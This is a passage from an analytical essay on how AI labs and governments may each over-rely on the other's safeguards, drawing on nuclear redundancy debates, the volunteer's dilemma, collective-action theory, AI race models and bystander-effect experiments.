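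Shared causes of failure are also hard to find by inspecting the safeguards themselves. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes power companies that tried to show a failure was isolated by showing that the backup equipment passed a test, or by comparing its individual parts with those of the equipment that failed. These attempts often ignored the organisational fault behind the failure. For example, replacing a page missing from an emergency manual does not fix the poor document checking that let it go missing, which may have affected other manuals. The NRC admits that its own methods can overestimate the risk as well as underestimate it.

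AI safety researchers have borrowed the idea of layered safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using several independent, overlapping layers, including controls outside the AI model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which a single safety technique fails with probability 1%, but several independent techniques all fail with probability one in ten billion. Reaching that figure takes five techniques. If a fifth of each technique's failures came from a cause that disabled all five, the probability that all five fail would be about 0.2%, or twenty million times higher.

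There is some direct evidence that AI systems share failures. In a classic experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs people wrote separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two recent studies of programs written by AI. One repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five coding agents and found substantial shared failure. The other compared twelve models on 224 problems and found that a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently, though using different models helped. These studies cover ordinary programming, but a government that checks a lab's work with the lab's own model, or with a rival model trained on much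 the same data, should expect some shared failures too.

### Sagan's warning about extra guards

Each safeguard discussed so far works the same with or without the others, as a valve does when a second valve is added. A person might work less hard because someone else is doing the same job. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that more guards could make the sites less secure, and in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) he gave three ways this could happen.

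An extra unit can add a new way for everything to fail, which Sagan calls a common-mode error. In his example, a plane can fly on one engine, and each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.01% chance of catching fire and destroying the plane. With one engine, the risk of a crash is about 1.01%. A second engine cuts that to about 0.03%, a third leaves it almost unchanged, and a fourth raises it to about 0.04%, because the extra chance of a fire outweighs the benefit of another spare. With guards, the equivalent of the fire is a guard secretly working for the attackers.

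Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells a case from one of Sagan's earlier books. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or communications had only failed. The bomber crashed about seven miles away. If it had hit the radar, it would have destroyed what it was there to check, and commanders might have concluded that a Soviet attack had begun. A milder version of this problem could arise in AI, where a government institute that holds its own copy of a model can test it without relying on the lab, but also gives thieves a second place to steal it from.

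Sagan's other two mechanisms depend on how people react to the extra protection. The first is social shirking, in which guards may be less vigilant because they know that others are on duty. Psychologists call the feeling behind it diffusion of responsibility. A lab is shirking if it skips a test because a government institute exists. The second is overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer may take on more dangerous work. A lab is overcompensating if it runs all its usual tests but releases a more dangerous model than it would have without the institute.

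How strong these effects are is another matter. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another's performance but pointed out that Sagan had assumed the size of the effect, and that there were no public data on it. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. With six guards, everybody is useless. Bunn tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added, or by 0.95. If an attack fails whenever at least one guard does the job, the combined effectiveness is as follows:

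| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.85 | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

So the collapse comes from the choice of subtraction. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible, because many sites around the world have large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't believe that a handful of guards cancel each other out. He also gave reasons why extra guards might make each one better. Guards at some American plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force also makes it possible to require that nobody handles a critical task alone, which makes it harder for a traitor to act. But Bunn also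 described dangers that Sagan hadn't mentioned, such as hurried background checks and exhausted staff, and cited interviews suggesting that both were already happening.

The engineer George Apostolakis wrote in *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004) that redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to nuclear security.

Later work hasn't settled the argument. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a security force and tested each mechanism separately. Infiltration by insiders made security worse as the force grew. Shirking alone only wasted guards, though it aggravated the damage from infiltration, and overcompensation alone didn't reduce security either. But the simulation tests only the logic of the argument, not how real guards behave. Ghaffarzadegan assumed, for instance, that shirking could never push a guard's effectiveness below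 55%, which largely rules out the collapse Sagan described before the simulation is run.

Sagan said in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), the transcript of a panel at Stanford, that the exchange with Bunn had made both of them realise how little good empirical work there was on insiders. They then collected cases together. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. This is decent evidence that guards can be the threat, but it doesn't show that adding guards increases theft, and it doesn't measure shirking.

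The evidence for shirking in organisations is mostly anecdotal. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that the problem was missed partly because there were so many reviewers. That may be right, but we can't tell from one crash whether ten reviewers would have caught the error, and nobody counts the faults that large review teams do catch.

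The 20% example shows when shirking between a lab and a government would be disastrous and when it would only be wasteful. The lab's safeguards alone bring the risk down to 10%. Independent monitoring that removes three quarters of whatever risk reaches it would bring the risk to 20% × 1/4 = 5%, even if the lab responded by abandoning every safeguard. That is still better than the lab managed by itself. But if the monitors only read the lab's report, and the lab abandons its safeguards because of them, the risk rises from 10% back to 20%. The same happens if monitors who could work independently stop doing so because they trust the lab. In this example, shirking by the lab leaves everyone worse off than before only if the monitoring is also weak or dependent.

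### Biological weapons: three layers and who credits them

The misuse of AI to make biological weapons is a good case for this kind of analysis because different organisations run the main layers of defence. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what gets through. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the order and the customer's identity. Public-health agencies can detect and contain an outbreak. Biosecurity specialists call overlapping defences a "web of prevention", which *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) compares to the layers in a chemical plant.

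These layers look much more independent of each other than a lab and an official who reads its report. Tricking a chatbot doesn't weaken a DNA supplier's checks, which work whichever model the customer used, if any. But each layer deserves credit only in some scenarios. DNA screening doesn't protect against chemical weapons, which labs often assess under the same heading as biological ones. A public-health response begins after an attack, so it deserves no credit in an estimate of how likely an attack is, but it may deserve a lot in an estimate of how likely an attack is to kill millions.

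Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) plans several protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons. They are filters on the model, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, searches for ways around the filters, intelligence on attackers and measures to protect the model from theft. Anthropic supplies all of these. The policy's entries on these weapons don't list DNA screening or a public-health response as safeguards. The policy also recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its models. Anthropic expects this to require measures that the developer would also supply itself.

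On its face, this policy does not double count, because it takes no explicit credit for what governments or DNA suppliers might do. But an analyst could still take such credit implicitly. How likely a small team is to cause a catastrophe depends partly on whether it can buy what it needs, so the analyst could conclude that a model adds little danger because a DNA supplier would stop the order. Anthropic calculates risk in its separate Risk Reports, so a reader would need to check those for this assumption. Double counting would also require a government to be less strict with DNA suppliers because the labs had filters.

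A lab that did want to count DNA screening as a safeguard would have trouble auditing it. The American framework of 2024 required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screened, but it did not require every supplier to screen. In May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise or replace it. A lab that relied on the framework in a 2024 estimate would therefore have needed to check that estimate a year later, and even in 2024 it should not have assumed that privately funded buyers would be screened. Britain's guidance of October 2024 was voluntary. Many suppliers screen without being required to, which helps, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

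OpenAI has promised to work with other labs on safety standards "with or without government support", so its commitment to that work doesn't depend on the government. The promise covers AI standards in general and doesn't establish who will pay for disease surveillance or check DNA orders.

A different weakness appears in Anthropic's plans for more capable models, ones that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic says it will identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share these with policymakers. This is sensible, since the lab may know things about its model that officials don't, but it also creates a coupling factor. If a government builds its detection programme entirely from the lab's list, both the programme and the lab's filters will probably miss any route the lab has overlooked.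 Officials could cheaply reduce this danger by having their own specialists write a list before they read Anthropic's.

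## When leaving it to others is rational: the volunteer's dilemma

Sagan worried that a guard who knows others are on duty will be less vigilant. If one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, and staying alert is tiring, it can be rational for a guard to relax and hope that somebody else is alert. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of *n* players decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. If at least one acts, everybody gets a benefit *b*. Each player who acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody acts, everybody gets nothing.

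Each player would rather act alone than let the disaster happen (*b* − *c* is more than 0), but would prefer that someone else act. The game has *n* stable outcomes, each with exactly one player acting. That player would do worse by stopping, and anyone who joined in would lose *c* and gain nothing. But Diekmann (1993) noted that players usually can't reach any of these outcomes without coordinating.

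Identical players who can't coordinate have no way of taking different roles. The usual solution is therefore an equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing alone) in which everyone abstains with the same probability *q*. A player who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A player who abstains gets *b* unless all *n* − 1 others abstain too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1). Players will leave the decision to chance only if both options are equally good:

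*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), so *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*

P(one player abstains) = *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

P(nobody acts) = *q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, so that *c*/*b* = 0.2, the results are:

| Players | Each acts with probability | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
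| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

A lone player always acts, but every additional player makes it more likely that nobody will. The chance that all the *other* players abstain is *c*/*b*, or 20%, whatever the size of the group. In a large group, counting the remaining player barely changes that figure, so the chance that everybody abstains approaches 20% too. Every volunteer in this game bears the cost, but Bergstrom (2012) showed in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* that larger groups also fail more often when many can offer and only one has to do the job.

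A more realistic interpretation of the random choice is that the cost of acting varies from case to case and outsiders can't see it. A government's decision whether to regulate then looks random to them, even though the government doesn't choose at random.

In this equilibrium, everyone correctly estimates how likely the others are to act. With two players, each acts 80% of the time and expects the same of the other, so neither acts one time in 25. A missing response therefore doesn't prove double counting. Suppose that 5% of pairs overestimate each other and never act, while the other 95% play the equilibrium. Nobody acts in 5% + 95% × 4% = 8.8% of all cases, and overestimation explains 57% of those. In groups of five, it would explain 28%.

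The four-part test for double counting doesn't distinguish these cases. An equilibrium player who abstains is also relying on a response that the other player hasn't undertaken to make, and is doing less because of it. Asking what the player would do on learning the other's plans doesn't help either, since the unlucky player and the overconfident one would both step in. The difference is whether the player overestimated the chance that the other would act, and a single failure can't show that. If an official gives labs an 80% chance of acting and they act about four times in five, the official isn't overconfident.

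### When both players expect too much

With two players and *c*/*b* = 0.2, acting is worth 0.8*b*, and waiting is worth *b* times the chance that the other player acts, so a player who puts that chance above 80% will wait. If both put it at 90%, both wait, expecting 0.9*b*, and both get nothing, so the chance that nobody acts rises from 4% to 100%.

The change is abrupt because players in equilibrium are exactly indifferent between acting and waiting, so even a small overestimate makes them wait. If their costs varied, a small overestimate would only make each of them somewhat less likely to act.

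Underestimating the chance that the other player will act does much less damage than overestimating it. If both put the chance at 70%, both act, and the pair loses 0.2*b* because one of them acted unnecessarily. If both put it at 90%, neither acts, and the pair loses the 1.8*b* it would have had with a single volunteer, nine times as much. This is a fair argument for leaning towards pessimism about the other player when two bodies could each stop the same disaster and can't ask each other whether they will act.

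In larger groups, players may wait for others to act even if they think each of the others probably won't. With five players, someone who gives each of the other four a 40% chance of acting will put the chance that at least one of them acts at 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%, and will wait.

The lab and the government in the original worked example were playing a version of this game. A response would have removed 15 percentage points of risk. Each acted as if responding were as bad for it as 5 points of risk, since it would accept a 10% risk rather than respond to lower it to 5%. That makes *c*/*b* one-third, which gives the same two-thirds limit as before. In equilibrium, each would respond two-thirds of the time, both would abstain one time in nine, and the average risk would be 6.7%, a third of the 20% that remained because of their overconfidence.

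### What people do in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), people played the game for money over 20 rounds, in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Everyone received 1 unit if anybody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2, so *c*/*b* was 0.2/0.8, or 25%. As in the equilibrium, each person was less likely to volunteer in a larger group. But larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer, the opposite of the equilibrium result.

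A later re-analysis, *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, fitted a model to the players' choices. The fitted rates below come from that model, so they smooth over the raw results, and the last column follows from them by multiplication:

| Group size | Each volunteers: equilibrium | Each volunteers: fitted | No volunteer: equilibrium | No volunteer: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
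| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

In the fitted model, people usually choose the better-paying option but sometimes don't, especially when the two options pay about the same. This moves everyone's chance of volunteering towards 50%, so people volunteer less often than in equilibrium when they are in pairs and more often when they are in groups of twelve. Large groups do better partly because somebody volunteers even when they could expect to earn more by leaving it to others.

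Large groups also did well when people played only once, so practice over 20 rounds doesn't explain the result. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, put 648 people in linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia into groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was €10, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. At €5, 31% of people in groups of three volunteered, close to the equilibrium rate. In the group of about 100, 21% volunteered, although the equilibrium rate was below 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer (though there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost). Among groups of three, only 67% had a volunteer when it cost €5, and 41% when it cost €8.

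*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) describes an experiment in which one person steadily lost money until a bystander paid a fixed cost to stop the loss. Most lone bystanders helped at once. With two bystanders, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer. Yet victims in larger groups got help sooner and more often. About 30% of people never helped, and a large group was less likely to consist entirely of such people.

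Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, tried to count the different kinds of people directly. Everyone in a group except one member received $10, and anyone who received it could give up a small sum to compensate that person. They had 30 seconds to volunteer, and only the first volunteer had to pay. When helping cost $1 and nobody would learn who had paid, 22% volunteered at the first possible instant, which makes sense only for someone who wants to be the one who helps. Another 21% wouldn't help even when nobody else could. When the cost rose to $4, the share who volunteered immediately fell to 15%, while the share who wouldn't help even then rose to 40%.

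The eager minority is more likely to rescue a large group than a small one. If 15% of potential helpers are eager, a group of seven has a 68% chance of including at least one, while a pair has a 28% chance. Few organisations can stop the release of a particular AI model, perhaps only its developer and one government, so small groups are more relevant here. The experiments, in which students made decisions about €10, are a poor guide to how often a lab would act, but they are evidence against the idea that adding responsible bodies always makes a response less likely. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, found a rule that fits both patterns. One person is more likely than a group to get the right thing done if most people would do it when alone, and less likely if most wouldn't.

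### Which safety tasks fit the game

The volunteer's dilemma applies only where one player's action is enough. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that people's efforts combine in different ways to produce public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. In a "best-shot" good, only the greatest effort counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit destroys it. In a "weakest-link" good, only the smallest effort counts. His example was a low island where each citizen builds part of the sea wall, and the flood comes in at the lowest part. In the more familiar kind of public good, everyone's efforts add up.

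Stopping one dangerous release is a best-shot task, since either the lab or the government can do it alone. Showing that a particular model can help to make a biological weapon is also a best-shot task, as long as the test is convincing and whoever runs it shares the result. These are the tasks that can go undone when the lab and the government are each too confident that the other will act.

Once several labs have a dangerous capability, protecting it from thieves is a weakest-link task, because thieves need to break into only the lab with the worst security. A lab that expects the others to act is then *more* willing to act itself, since strong security is worth paying for only if the other labs have it too. If a lab wrongly expects the others to act, it wastes money, and if every lab expects the others not to act, they all give up. The fear that others won't act is behind the labs' claim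 that none of them can slow down alone.

Each software flaw repaired before criminals use it removes one way in, so the total protection is roughly the sum of everyone's repairs. If a lab and a government each count on the other for too much, part of the work goes undone. Suppose each wants 10 units of repair work done in total and expects 6 from the other. Each supplies 4, so 8 get done instead of 10.

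Whether a task is weakest-link or best-shot can depend on who does it. Good security is a weakest-link task among labs, but one government could raise the worst lab's standards with a single law. If each lab puts off improving its security because it expects the law, and legislators put off the law because they expect the labs to agree on a standard, the labs and legislators are in a best-shot game again.

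### Free riding and expected rescue

All the players in Diekmann's game would rather act than let the disaster happen, but many labs may not share that preference. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $1 billion and prevents $20 billion of harm, of which the lab would suffer 2%, or $400 million. The lab would lose $600 million by acting, even if it were certain that nobody else would act. Because *c* is greater than *b* for this lab, it is a free rider rather than a player in a volunteer's dilemma.

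Mancur Olson made this the basis of a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each member of a group compares the whole cost of contributing with only its own share of the benefit, which is usually small in a large group. Olson concluded that larger groups fall further short of the best amount of a shared good and are less likely to supply even a minimal amount. The exception is a group with a member so large that it gains even if it bears the whole cost itself. Olson noticed that the small members then tend to exploit the large one.

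A government could be the large member here. If its citizens would suffer half of the $20 billion harm, preventing it is well worth $1 billion to the government, and a lab that leaves the job to the government may be right to expect it to act. But the government may misjudge the lab. If officials assume that the lab stands to lose as much as the public does, they may wait for the lab to act, and that mistake alone is enough to mean that nobody does.

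Olson's claim about group size has not held up well as a general law. Isaac, Walker and Williams reported in 1994 that groups of 40 and 100 provided a public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that projects such as Wikipedia, Linux and US blood donation, which has 9.2 million donors a year, survive because some people want to be the ones who contribute.

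His reasoning about costs and shares is harder to dismiss for companies. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain why the usual pressures on a company to make safe products may be weak in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't avoid buying a dangerous one. Some of the harm also falls on people who aren't customers, and the company pays little for it unless courts or regulators make it pay. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, add that a company that takes on the ethical problems alone may fall behind its competitors. They find the same problem inside companies, where an engineer who refuses unethical work may lose the job to someone else. They suggest a binding professional code like those in medicine.

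A lab might also take less care because it correctly expects a rescue. The economist James Buchanan described this in 1975 as the Samaritan's dilemma, in which someone who can't bear to leave others in trouble gives them less reason to stay out of it. Suppose precautions cost a lab 3 units. If it skips them, an incident follows in which the lab loses 10 without government help and 2 with it. Helping costs the government 10 and leaves the public with 5 units of harm, for a total loss of 15, while doing nothing leaves the public with 50. Once the incident has happened, the government will help, because 15 is less than 50. The lab foresees this, so it accepts a loss of 2 instead of paying 3 for precautions, and the public loses 15 that the precautions would have saved.

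This example isn't double counting, because nobody has a false belief and the response does arrive. A government threat to let the disaster run its course wouldn't help much, because no lab would believe it. Charging the lab for the rescue might help. If the charge were more than 1 unit, skipping the precautions would cost the lab more than 3 units, so the lab would take the precautions.

The lab may still be wrong about what a rescue can achieve. A government can help hospitals recover from a cyberattack, but it can't recall a stolen model that criminals have already copied. A lab that expects to lose 2 in that case, when it would really lose 10, is both relying on the response and overestimating its effect. A government may also neglect its own emergency planning because it expects labs to use their best models for defence whenever something goes wrong.

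### Models of competition between labs

Formal work on AI has mostly modelled development as a race. Askell and colleagues argue that companies might all prefer to develop AI responsibly, yet spend too little on safety because each fears falling behind. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust between developers, large gains from cooperating, small losses for anyone who cooperates alone, small gains from betraying the others, and large losses if no one cooperates.

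In a race like this, trust makes a lab safer, because a lab that expects its rivals to be careful risks less by being careful itself. In the volunteer's dilemma, expecting others to act is a reason to do nothing. A lab's trust in its rivals could therefore make it more careful, while its trust in its regulator makes it less careful. Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, so they allow for false beliefs. However, they treat government regulation mainly as one source of incentives, alongside markets and liability law.

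Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, put numbers on the race. Suppose that two labs are close to a large prize *B*. Two safe labs share it and get *B*/2 each, while a safe lab racing an unsafe one gets nothing. An unsafe lab works *s* times as fast, so per unit of time it earns *sB* against a safe lab and *sB*/2 against an unsafe one, but with probability *r* it suffers a disaster and loses everything. The labs do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when:

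*B*/2 > (1 − *r*) × *sB*/2, so *r* > 1 − 1/*s*

A lab that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe will choose safety only when:

½(*B*/2 + 0) > ½(1 − *r*)(*sB* + *sB*/2), so *r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If cutting corners makes a lab 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. When the chance of disaster is between them, both labs cut corners, though both would be better off if they were safe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in this range, makes no difference above it and does harm below it by slowing worthwhile work. Their calculation counts the labs' lost winnings in a disaster but leaves out harm to the rest of the world, so 33% shouldn't be read as an acceptable chance of catastrophe.

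This model represents the regulator as a fixed probability that an unsafe lab gets caught in each round and loses that round's earnings. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which labs can instead promise each other to be safe. Either the other lab or an outside institution such as the EU slows down any lab that breaks its promise, while labs that never promised go unpunished. This made labs safer where safety is collectively beneficial, without discouraging risk-taking where the risk was worthwhile.

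In both models, labs tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more, and penalties directly reduce those earnings. A lab therefore has no separate belief about the regulator that could be wrong, and the regulator makes no decision based on what it expects from the lab. Double counting requires both, so it can't arise in these models.

The lab's half of the mistake is easy to add. Suppose that the true chance of disaster is 90% and *s* is 1.5. A lab that knows this chooses safety, which earns it 0.25*B* on average, over cutting corners, which earns 0.11*B*. Now suppose the lab believes that a regulator will prevent a third of disasters. It puts the risk at 60%, below the 78% limit, and expects to earn 0.45*B* by cutting corners. If the regulator does nothing, the lab earns 0.11*B* on average when it could have earned 0.25*B*. Adding the government's half would mean making the government a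 player with its own costs and its own, possibly false, beliefs about the labs.

### Labs and governments as unequal players

The players in Diekmann's original game are interchangeable, so it's reasonable to doubt whether the game applies at all to a lab and a government, which clearly differ.

The equilibrium for unequal players is strange because the player with the greater burden acts more often. Suppose that acting costs the lab half of what it would gain, because it would lose revenue, and costs the government only a tenth of what it would gain. The lab is indifferent between acting and waiting only if the government abstains with probability 0.5, which is the lab's ratio of cost to benefit. By the same reasoning, the government is indifferent only if the lab abstains with probability 0.1. The lab therefore acts 90% of the time and the government 50%, and both abstain 5% of the time.

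People don't seem to behave like this. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Healy and Pate in which people with higher costs volunteered less. When players' costs differ, it's more natural for the one with the lower cost to act and for the other, knowing this, to wait. This is one of the stable outcomes with a single volunteer, and it suggests that unequal costs can prevent the mistake by making it obvious who should act.

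But a lab and a government are unequal in several ways at once. The lab may think the job obviously belongs to the government, which has the authority to bind every competitor, while the government may think it belongs to the lab, which has the model and the experts. Each then has a sensible reason to be 90% sure that the other will act, so neither does. Two identical players would have no such reason, so inequality can also make double counting more likely.

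The order of events also matters. If the lab decides first and does nothing, a government that can see this and still has time will act, because it prefers acting to disaster. Waiting does less harm when others can see it, but it isn't safe. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit them all. The round ended as soon as someone invested. About 84% of groups succeeded, and in roughly two-thirds of those the investment came at the last moment. These players could see a clock, but a government waiting for a lab to act may not know when its last chance will be, especially if the lab hasn't told it what the model can do.

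Diekmann thought the game has a definite rational answer only if the players can talk freely. A lab and a government can. Talking would correct their false beliefs about each other, but it wouldn't settle which of them should reduce the risk. Each would still prefer that the other do it, and the lab may start selling the model while they argue.

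## Who reports the danger: bystander experiments and security disclosure

A government has to know about a danger before it can argue with a lab about it, so whoever discovers the danger has to report it. Reporting is itself a response to the danger, and people may be tempted to leave it to each other, as in the volunteer's dilemma, because it takes little effort and one report is often enough. Psychologists have studied that temptation since the 1960s, and technology companies face it whenever a security flaw affects several of them.

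### The seizure experiment

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and the New York Times reported that 38 people had watched without phoning the police. Later researchers have questioned that account. At the time, most commentators blamed apathy or city life. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) suggested that the number of witnesses might be part of the explanation, and designed an experiment to test this.

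Each participant, a student at New York University, sat alone in a small room and joined a discussion about college life over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter claimed not to be listening. All the other voices were recordings. In one, a young man mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he seemed to have one. He grew louder and less coherent, asked for help, choked, and went silent about two minutes after he began speaking. The participant could not find out what the other listeners were doing. Darley and Latané varied how many other people seemed to be listening, and timed how long the participant took to leave the room and report the seizure.

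| Apparent witnesses, including the participant | Reported before the victim went silent | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who believed they were the only witness eventually reported the seizure. Among those who thought four other people could hear it, 38% still hadn't reported it after six minutes, when the experiment stopped. The groups were small (the 31% is four people out of thirteen), so the percentages are imprecise, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

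Darley and Latané suggested three reasons why a witness might do less when others are present: responsibility for helping is shared, blame for not helping is shared, and the witness can assume that somebody else is already dealing with it. Only the third resembles double counting, because it alone involves a belief about what other people are doing. Someone who feels less responsible, or less likely to be blamed, may know that nobody has reported anything.

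The experiment doesn't separate these reasons, and the participants' own explanations don't help much. People in the larger groups said they knew others were listening but that this had made no difference to them. Many of those who never left their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was being taken care of. Darley and Latané had the impression that these people were still trying to make up their minds and had never decided to leave the job to others. By contrast, the lab in the worked example calculated a risk of 8% and went ahead.

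A smaller part of the experiment is more relevant to labs and governments, which differ in what they know and can do. For five participants, the other listener claimed to be a premedical student (an undergraduate preparing for medical school) who occasionally worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five reported the seizure, in 60 seconds on average, even though they could have left it to someone who seemed better qualified. Five people can't establish much, but Darley and Latané's explanation is plausible: treating a seizure takes training, while fetching the experimenter doesn't. By the same reasoning, a lab might sensibly leave fixing a problem to somebody with more authority, but it would still have no excuse for leaving them to report it.

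### The witness's chance of helping and the victim's chance of help

The percentages in the table describe one witness. The victim cares whether anybody at all will come, and five reluctant witnesses may be as good as one willing one. If each of *n* witnesses reports with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

P(at least one reports) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For reports made before the victim went silent, this gives 85% with one witness, 85% with two and 84% with five. Each witness in the group of five was much less likely to have acted by then than a lone witness, but the victim's chance of help was about the same. The group of five would have been slower to report, however. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a single witness would have reported it about half the time and a group of five almost never.

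These groups are hypothetical, because each participant was the only real person listening. Real witnesses might hear someone else's door open and relax, or they might all hesitate for the same reason. When Darley and Latané asked 65 participants what had gone through their minds, 26 said they hadn't known exactly what was happening. If everyone in a group shared that doubt, it would act like the common cause that disables several safeguards at once, and the formula would overestimate the chance that someone in a large group responds.

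Later research supports the finding about individuals. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from studies of more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others made a person less likely to help, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations. Fischer and colleagues suggest this is because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and are less likely to doubt what they see.

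In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described by the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of those sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with another person. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. If two real witnesses each behaved like the participants who had company, the woman's chance of getting help from at least one of them would fall from 50% to 12% with the small man, but rise from 44% to 64% with the large one. On that assumption, whether a second witness is good for the victim depends on how serious the danger looks.

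In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined surveillance footage of 219 real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander stepped in during 91% of the conflicts, even though about 77% of the people present did nothing. On average, nearly four of about 16 bystanders did something, such as blocking an attacker or calming someone down.

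Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by about 1.1. If the chance with a small crowd were 80%, ten more people would raise it to about 91%. This is good evidence against the popular idea that a crowd will stand and watch, but it doesn't test whether each person becomes less willing to help as the crowd grows. Philpot and colleagues also counted attempts to help, whether or not they worked. Their overall intervention rate is higher than earlier estimates. A 1983 study of official case files found attempts at mediation in only 11% of assaults, and a 2017 study of police files found intervention in 74%. Philpot and colleagues argue that written records miss a lot of what bystanders do, which seems likely.

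Someone who learns that an AI model is dangerous is probably in a position more like that of a participant in the intercom experiment than a bystander at a street fight. Bystanders in the street can see the fight and anyone who steps in. Inside a lab, few people may know about a test result, they may disagree about what it means, and they can't see whether a colleague or a rival has already told the authorities. But the experiments studied individuals who had a minute or two to decide, whereas a company has months, along with lawyers and procedures.

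### Taking other people's calm as a sign of safety

Latané and Darley later described helping as a series of steps. As EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* summarises them, a bystander has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency and then take responsibility for acting. Diffusion of responsibility interferes with the third step. But people can also fail to recognise an emergency because everyone around them looks unconcerned, when the others may look that way only because they are watching for a reaction too.

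Participants on the intercom could not see or hear how the other listeners were reacting, so any effect came from merely knowing that others were listening. Fischer's participants had somebody sitting beside them, so his result could reflect either diffusion of responsibility or the influence of the other person's behaviour.

In the formula for an all-in estimate, someone reassured by other people's calm lowers P(harm | no response), because they now think there is less danger to begin with. Someone who assumes that another person is dealing with the danger raises P(response). Someone who only feels less responsible may not change either number. Only the assumption that another person is dealing with the danger meets the first two parts of the test for double counting.

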